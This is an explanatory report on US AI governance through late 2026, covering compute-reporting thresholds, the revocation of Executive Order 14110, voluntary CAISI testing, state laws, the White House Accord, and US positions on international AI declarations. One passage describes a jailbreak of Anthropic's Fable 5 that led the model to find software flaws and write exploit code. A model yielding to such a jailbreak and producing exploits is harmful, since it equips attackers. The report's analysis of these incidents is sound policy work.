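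The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower because these models are much smaller but could still help someone design a pathogen. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach that threshold in a little over three days.

The November 2026 rule on remote access starts to apply at 758 H100s. Under Executive Order 14110, an American company could own a cluster about 130 times that size before it had to file a report.

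No publicly known model had crossed 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold, to train GPT-4. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was one of the first models to clearly cross it, with several times 10²⁶ by Epoch's estimate. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. But the reporting duty also covered planned training, so xAI would have had to report the project in 2024, while it was preparing the model and building a cluster of about 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis.

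### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

The case for a compute threshold is largely practical. A company can calculate before training starts, from the number of chips and days, whether a run will cross it. Testers can check for dangerous abilities only once the model exists, and the results depend on how hard they try. Compute also roughly tracks capability, which is why developers spend billions of dollars on it. A high threshold leaves out universities and small companies.

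The argument against a compute threshold is that more compute doesn't always mean more capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with only about two-thirds of the threshold amount, and with less compute than OpenAI had used for the weaker GPT-4.5 six months earlier. Developers keep finding ways, including distillation, to get the same capability from fewer operations. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models as methods improve, and catches more harmless ones as budgets grow.

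This objection would have been much more serious if crossing the threshold had meant a ban. Under section 4.2, a company that crossed it with a harmless model had to spend some staff time on reporting. Missing a dangerous model was the worse mistake, and Commerce could reduce that risk because the order let it redefine the thresholds.

The order's training-compute threshold has remained in use after the order itself ended. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights used it, as the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe, and several state laws and bills have since adopted it.

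### The proposal for quarterly reports

The Commerce Department began demanding information from the largest developers in early 2024, but it had no standing procedure for doing so. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed one that September in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Companies above the thresholds would have reported every quarter and answered follow-up questions from BIS, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

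BIS expected the rule to affect only a small number of "well-resourced technology companies." Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* explains that companies that failed to comply risked civil and criminal penalties. The firm told its clients to expect a final rule within months. BIS had not issued one when Trump took office, so he ended an early version of a reporting system for AI developers, and the United States never had a permanent one.

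### What Trump revoked and what survived

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden-era orders. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which gave the reasons. According to CustomsMobile's text of the order, existing AI policies were "barriers to American AI innovation," and AI systems had to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas." The new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration added that Biden's order had foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime.

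None of the administration's reasons fits section 4.2 well. Ideological bias has nothing to do with reporting the location of a computing cluster, and requiring reports from a few of the world's richest companies is a small barrier to innovation. Executive Order 14179 doesn't mention the reporting duty, training runs or red-team tests. The reasons apply better to other parts of Biden's order and to the fear that reporting would lead to licensing.

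The revocation ended the reporting duty and removed the main basis for the BIS proposal, but it did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Trump told his advisers to review those actions and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of the new policy. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on how the government uses and buys AI.

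The Defense Production Act is still law, so a future president could try to restore the duty with another order. CAISI, which Biden set up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, also survived. When the administration renamed it in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security." Its main work, testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

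### What binds developers in December 2026

Some rules have bound American developers since January 2025, but almost none of them are federal laws written specifically for AI.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Binding on developers? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | In effect | No | Nobody |
| Executive Order 14409 on frontier models | In effect since June 2026 | No | Nobody |
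| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic | Lifted June 30, 2026 | Yes, for 18 days | Federal government |
| White House Accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | No | Nobody directly |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | California attorney general |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed October 2026 | Mainly concern auditors | State of California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Yes | State of Illinois |
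| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Yes, from that date | New York attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | No | Nobody unless it passes |

General law also applies to AI companies. Private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission are investigating or suing over alleged harms from AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

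### Federal testing by consent

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the government test their models before release. In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed so testers can see what the models can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

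Officials probably learn more from these tests than they would have learned from the reports that section 4.2 required, since they can examine the model itself. But the tests depend on the companies' consent, and CAISI can't order a company to fix a problem or delay a release. The center is also weak within the government, and Congress has never given it a legal basis of its own. Its previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

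In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence. By then the administration had renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Since September 2026, the administration has preferred to call AI "super intelligence", regardless of what the systems can do.

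In the spring of 2026, the White House came close to issuing an executive order that would have asked developers to share their most advanced models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump reportedly feared that this would hold American companies back in their competition with Chinese models, and the White House pulled the draft on May 21, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, which asks for 30 days.

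Under the new order, agencies are to test models' cyber abilities with classified benchmarks and use the results, rather than training compute, to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model." This can catch capable models that take little compute to train, but a company can't work out in advance whether its model will count. Participation is voluntary, and the order forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance on AI products, according to Defense One (2026).

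The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this could fail if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

Outsiders can't judge the second of these. The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the testing framework, but it released neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released either when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

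### When export law stopped an American release

The strongest federal action against an American AI developer was a license requirement, imposed ten days after Trump signed the order against licensing.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and Fable 5, which had more safeguards, went to the public. On June 12 Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company needed a license before it gave either model to any foreign person anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He cited export laws meant to keep civilian technology from adversaries' military intelligence services.

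The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the only way to comply was to switch off both models for everyone. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company could not check users' nationality in real time.

According to Anthropic, the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often.

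The company has an interest in calling the jailbreak minor, and the government has not published its evidence. But if the company is right, blocking Fable 5 denied foreign attackers little capability, because they could download Kimi instead.

Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide computing power for government research. *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* reports that these commitments were voluntary, but that Lutnick kept the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke them.

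In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the situation an "ad hoc regulatory environment." Anthropic itself wants Congress to let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process grounded in technical facts, and it objected that the June directive did not follow such a process.

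Lutnick's letter is hard to classify as restraint on rivals or self-restraint. Its legal basis and stated target were foreign, but it took an American product away from American customers, which Executive Order 14110 could not have done. The administration had removed a reporting duty on the grounds that it was a barrier to innovation, yet it was ready to stop a release outright when it saw a threat from abroad.

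The government has also punished a developer for limiting itself. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### State laws

Since January 2025, states have written most of the binding rules for developers. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law aimed at the most powerful models. It uses the threshold from Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations, and counts compute used in later fine-tuning as well as in the first training run. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties.

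Those companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers above the compute threshold have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

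SB 53 goes beyond section 4.2 in some ways, since the public can read the companies' plans and the state can fine a company that ignores its own. But it sets no limit on how much risk a company may take, and California officials can't use it to block a release. A million-dollar fine is also small for a company such as OpenAI.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a similar design. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

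Illinois went further in SB 315 by requiring safety audits, so developers there can't rely on their own assurances alone. The value of such a law depends on who does the audits. California adopted SB 813 and AB 1405 in October 2026, and Crowell & Moring describes the state's new laws as creating a process for validating AI auditors.

There is little agreement about what an auditor should check. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel at which Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, said lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said his colleagues were considering how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

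Laws like these affect the whole country because a developer won't usually write separate safety plans for California and Texas. They can't bind Chinese laboratories that do no business in the state that passed them, which is one reason the federal government has tried to block such laws.

### Washington's campaign against state laws

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. It normally takes an act of Congress, and Congress has so far refused to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

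Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge those laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework that would bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep general laws against fraud and laws protecting children, according to The Decoder's *White House AI plan hands Big Tech the federal preemption*. The White House argued that a patchwork of state laws would undermine the country's "ability to lead in the global AI race," according to FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework*.

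In July the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. EPIC is right that none of these measures is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) makes the same point, and in late November it still listed a first court ruling on the administration's theories as something to watch for.

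Pressure on the states has worked where legal authority has not. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a version based on notices to the public. In Utah, Fiefia's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Each state has either Republican legislators who favor some regulation or Democratic leaders who had already voted for it, so the letter and the litigation probably made a difference.

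The campaign has failed in other states. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the industry asked him to veto it, and California, New York and Illinois have kept their laws.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Each company promised four layers of checks:

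- internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack or gain access to systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and set standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the line that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

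The Accord is voluntary and has no penalty for companies that break it. It doesn't require the companies to publish their audits or send them to the government, so officials might know less about a training run than they would have under section 4.2. The Accord may still have some legal weight, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and a company that falsely claims to have an independent auditor would risk such action.

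Cooperation also carries a legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development, and the regular meetings might strengthen their case. Companies that wanted to agree on a slower pace would therefore be safer if a law required it.

Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from many of the same companies in July and September 2023, and section 4.2 followed in October. It is not clear that the Accord will lead to anything similar. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which has until about February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

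### Bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law that requires AI developers to test, report on or limit their models. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It deals with outside audits, incident reports and transparency about risks.

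The dispute is over what the states would give up in return. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes an earlier House draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the idea, and Fiefia has since called three years "a lifetime in AI." The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding their own duties for developers in the three areas it covers. In November, Trahan proposed making the act a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte has not agreed.

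Trahan's new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). No current federal measure covers this, since the testing agreements and Executive Order 14409 apply to finished models before release.

Like the chip bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, and a new House caucus on AI safety has members from both parties. Even so, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expects a comprehensive law within a year. Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so any federal duty on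 developers before 2029 will need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

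## Why did the United States refuse to sign the Paris declaration?

On February 11, 2025, early in the second Trump administration, dozens of governments signed a joint statement on AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not. The statement imposed no limits, so a wish to avoid limits can't fully explain the American refusal, and the US government has never explained it in detail. The available evidence is a speech, some press reports, and the other AI texts that the United States accepted or rejected before and after the summit.

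### What the signatories agreed to

France and India chaired the Paris summit. It was the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories affirmed six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to narrow the digital divide between countries;
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
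- helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- using AI in ways that are good for workers and labor markets;
- making AI "sustainable for people and the planet";
- coordinating international governance of AI.

They linked these aims to the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015 and which cover poverty, health, climate and other matters. They also announced a platform to support public-interest AI projects and welcomed a new observatory to track AI's energy use.

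The statement created no duties, and eWeek called it a non-binding pledge. It also left out military AI. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft dated four days before the signing, has a footnote that restricts the text to civil uses, as at the earlier summits.

On safety, the Paris declaration was milder than the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States had signed 15 months earlier. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Paris declaration has one short paragraph on safety, in which the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promised to keep working on the risks that AI poses to the reliability of information. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control.

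The passage with the most practical consequences concerned the United Nations. The signatories reaffirmed a commitment to start a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which UN members had agreed to in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Negotiators made one late change to this passage, replacing the signatories' claim to have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" with a weaker statement that they took note of discussions in international forums.

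The official copy of the declaration that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) posted lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. China signed, and so did many close American allies, including Canada, Japan, Australia and South Korea. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a slightly higher total of 61 countries and regional blocs.

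### The American reasons

The United States did not immediately explain its refusal, according to Reuters. Britain refused on the same day, but Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson claimed to be "not aware of the US reasons or position," Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* reported.

Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest statement of American thinking in his speech at the summit, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025). He told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off." He also argued that when a dominant company calls for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or protect the company from competitors.

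Much of Vance's speech was a complaint about Europe. He criticized the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He did call for international regulatory regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it, but gave no example of one.

Later in the speech, Vance called for more restraint on adversaries. Authoritarian governments, he said, had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He said the administration would protect American chips and "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities," and he warned other governments that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master." He didn't name China, but he gave 5G equipment and subsidized technology exports as examples. China was about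 to sign the same statement as France and India. Vance was asking friendly governments to regulate AI less and to help the United States keep it from rivals.

Vance's speech is limited evidence of why the United States refused to sign. He did not discuss the statement, and his main argument, that excessive regulation could destroy the AI industry, doesn't fit a text that imposes no obligations. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, a comment by the philosopher John Tasioulas, draws on the speech for insight into the American decision. That inference is reasonable, but the administration never confirmed it.

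Another possible reason is that the United States disliked the declaration's wording. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that it had raised concerns about the language. The administration's other decisions suggest which words it disliked. On his first day in office, Trump began withdrawing the country from the Paris climate agreement and ordered an end to federal diversity programs. The AI statement had "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title, and its signatories endorsed gender equality and the Sustainable Development Goals. Three weeks after the summit, an American diplomat told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" those goals. This explanation fits the statement better than Vance's argument about regulation, because the statement contains this language.

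Timing may also have played a part. Vance told the summit that the administration was still writing its AI Action Plan, which appeared five months later. The administration had also just canceled its predecessor's AI policy, so it had little reason to endorse a text praising the summits its predecessor had helped shape.

### Britain's refusal

Britain gave almost the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain agreed with much of the text and signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Starmer's office denied that it was following Trump.

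Many people also thought the summit had achieved too little. Tasioulas called it a missed opportunity, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted more urgency about security risks and the speed of AI progress. But critics could find the statement weak without advising governments to reject it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, found it hard to see what in the statement the British government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organization, thought the refusal endangered Britain's reputation as a leader on AI safety.

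Some evidence supports Britain's explanation. The statement contained almost nothing about cyberattacks or weapons, and three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But a year later Britain endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi, which contains even less about governance and no firmer commitments on security. If Britain refused the Paris statement because it was too vague, it should have refused the New Delhi one too.

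Tasioulas attributed Britain's refusal to sign partly to strategic alignment with the United States. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, in part because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. A wish to stay close to Washington would explain both British decisions, since Britain did what the United States did each time. It would also mean that a country need not lead in AI to turn down such a text.

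### What Washington accepted before and after

The United States has taken positions on many international AI texts since 2023, and China's position on each is a useful comparison.

| Date | Text or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it |
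| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed | Did not sign |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Signed, never ratified | Not a party |
| September 2024 | UN Global Digital Compact | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | Did not sign | Signed |
| August 2025 | UN resolution creating the panel and the Dialogue | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |
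| November 2025 | Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) pact on AI | Approved | Approved |
| February 2026 | UN vote appointing the panel's members | Voted against | Supported |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration on technology and supply chains | Signed | Not a party |

Under Biden, the United States usually signed international AI agreements and sometimes led the work on them. It drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. In Seoul, it joined 26 other countries and the EU in agreeing to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. That agreement came closer to discussing a limit on developers than anything in the Paris statement.

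The Trump administration did not reject every AI initiative that followed the declaration. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which the Paris signatories had promised to support. The resolution passed by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In the same meeting, the American representative demanded a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. She could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution too, but the UN's summary records no American objection to it.

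The US position had hardened by February 2026, when the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the 40 experts the Secretary-General had recommended for the panel. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence." She said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition this century.

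The panel has no regulatory power. Its experts serve three-year terms and publish an annual report summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities and risks. Britain, the EU, Canada, Israel and South Korea welcomed the panel. The American objection therefore makes more sense as opposition to a UN role in AI than as a complaint about the panel's powers.

Eight days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation to the summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He accused forums such as the Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear," and described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucratic control. He argued that rules on AI should be local, and offered other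 countries American chips, models and development finance so that they could build systems under their own control.

The next day, the Indian government published the summit's declaration, with the United States among its supporters. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists two international organizations and 90 countries as supporters, including China, Russia and Iran. Like the Paris statement, the declaration contains no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) pointed out.

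The wording, however, is very different. The word "governance" appears five times in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration. The New Delhi text also omits "safety," "human rights," "inclusive" and "sustainable," and it uses "voluntary" ten times. Its supporters promised to respect national sovereignty and recognized the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures." This language suited Washington, although the declaration was largely symbolic and Kratsios had advised countries the day before against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts.

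### Trump's speech in Shenzhen

Trump stated the American position most broadly on November 19, 2026, in Shenzhen, at the annual leaders' meeting of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies. Xi Jinping chaired the meeting. A year earlier, with Trump absent, Xi had used the forum to promote a world organization that could set rules for AI, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025).

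Trump told APEC leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI." Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) also quotes him as calling the technology "almost completely good," with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, though he did not say by whom.

Taken literally, "anything to control" AI would include much of the Trump administration's own policy. The BIS rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump spoke. Four days earlier, the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration, which set out a framework for protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports. Six of those partners, including India, Japan and South Korea, had signed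 the Paris statement. Trump had also agreed with Xi in September to hold regular talks on AI. He was willing to organize other governments around controls that served American aims, so his objection was to rules they might write for American companies.

### What refusing a free text can show

The United States would have given up nothing by signing the Paris declaration, and it lost little except some goodwill by refusing. The refusal is therefore poor evidence of how Washington would respond to an agreement that required real sacrifice.

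The administration may have refused to sign because non-binding texts can lead to new institutions. The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 was not binding, yet within 17 months it had led to a 40-member UN panel. An administration that wanted to keep the UN out of AI had good reason not to reaffirm the compact's plan in Paris. But if this was the motive, the administration acted on it inconsistently, because six months later it let the General Assembly create both of the planned bodies without asking for a vote.

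The New Delhi declaration is the best test of why the United States refused to sign in Paris. It came from the same series of summits, China and Britain endorsed it, and the same American administration was in office. The United States signed once the language about governance, inclusion and sustainability was gone. This is strong evidence against the idea that Washington refuses to join international statements on AI, or to sign alongside China, and it suggests that the content of the Paris text mattered. The comparison is imperfect because a year had passed and the administration had by then settled its AI policy.

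Neither text contained a limit, so comparing them can't show whether the United States opposes limits as such. Its actions elsewhere are better evidence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, a harsher step than any of these summits had proposed. The United States will restrict an American developer when it makes the decision itself, but it has been much less willing to let other governments take part in such decisions, even through a panel that only writes reports.

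The American lead in AI explains part of the refusal. Vance told the summit that the United States led in AI and meant to keep its lead, and the American representative at the UN justified her vote by citing strategic competition. But the United States was also ahead when Biden's officials signed at Bletchley and Seoul. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months covers 2023 to the end of 2025, so a sudden change in the lead is unlikely to account for the change in policy. The change of president is a better explanation.

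The two administrations differ less on binding limits on AI than on non-binding declarations. Biden's government signed the Council of Europe convention, the first legally binding treaty on AI, in September 2024, but the United States has not ratified it. The convention also exempts national security and lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies.

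## What did the 2025 AI Action Plan change?

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, five months after Vance told delegates at the Paris summit that the Trump administration was still writing it. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser, signed the introduction.

The plan is a list of recommendations to federal agencies, more than 90 by Michele Hujber's count. *2025 AI Action Plan*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying mainly to government, not the private sector. The plan therefore changed no company's legal duties on the day it appeared. Trump had ended the reporting duty for developers six months earlier, and the plan gave that decision a fuller justification and gave agencies a program for acting on it.

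### The argument

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio began by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, which they compared to the space race. They wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. They used "ecosystem" to mean the chips, models, software and applications that other companies and countries build on.

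If the size of the ecosystem decides the race, anything that slows American companies is a handicap. The three officials wanted the private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" and thought AI too important to smother with state or federal rules "at this early stage." Every country that builds on American technology makes the ecosystem larger, so the government should help companies export complete packages of hardware, models and software to allies. Adversaries need advanced chips for both economic and military purposes, so the government should deny them those chips.

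The claim about domestic rules is the weakest part of this argument. It holds only if the rules slow developers enough to matter, and the officials didn't estimate how much time or money anyone had lost because of Biden's order. They objected that it "foreshadowed" an onerous regime, so their complaint was about rules that might follow. They also never defined victory. The space race had a recognizable end, the Moon landing, but the plan contains no measure of when the United States would be far enough ahead to allow more rules at home.

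The case for a large ecosystem can also justify selling to China. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes the American ecosystem larger. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made this argument about a week before the plan appeared, when he defended letting Nvidia sell the H20 again. He wanted Chinese developers to come to depend on American technology. The administration thus called for denying adversaries advanced compute in the same month that it reopened sales of a chip it had banned in April. It could defend both decisions as ways of winning the race, so that goal does little to settle how strict chip controls should be.

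### Whom the recommendations would bind

The recommendations differ in whom they would bind and in how firmly the White House worded them.

| Who would face the limit | Recommended action | How firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Checks on the location of advanced AI chips | Agencies should "explore" them |
| Rivals | Export controls on parts of chipmaking machines | Commerce should develop them |
| Allies | Matching US export controls | Trade penalties for allies that refuse |
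| US states | Less federal AI funding for states with restrictive AI rules | Agencies should limit funding where the law allows |
| US laboratories with federal research money | Screening of DNA orders | Mandatory, with enforcement |
| US companies that sell AI to the government | Models free from "top-down ideological bias" | Condition of a contract |
| US frontier developers | CAISI tests for national security risks | In partnership with developers |

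Location checks would help BIS find smuggled chips. A chip could, for example, exchange timed signals with a server at a known location, and the delay would limit how far away the chip could be. But the White House asked agencies only to explore the idea with industry. The Chip Security Act would require the checks. The plan was firmer about chipmaking equipment. The United States and its allies already controlled complete machines but left many components uncontrolled, so a Chinese company could buy parts to build or maintain its own machines. The White House told Commerce to write new controls on these sub-systems. The plan also called for intelligence agencies to help trace diverted chips and for more inspections in countries where BIS has no export control officer. None of these recommendations set a ceiling on the speed of the chips that China could buy. BIS raised that ceiling six months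 later.

The plan offered allies the full range of American AI technology, but they were to adopt American export controls and not "backfill," meaning sell China what American companies no longer could. The White House recommended two penalties for allies that backfilled. The Foreign Direct Product Rule lets Washington require a license for goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Secondary tariffs would tax a country's exports to the United States because of its trade with a third country. These penalties would restrict Dutch or Japanese companies to slow Chinese ones, and the Dutch and Japanese governments would have no vote on the rules. The White House also advised against relying only on multilateral treaty bodies, which fits its later opposition to a UN role in AI.

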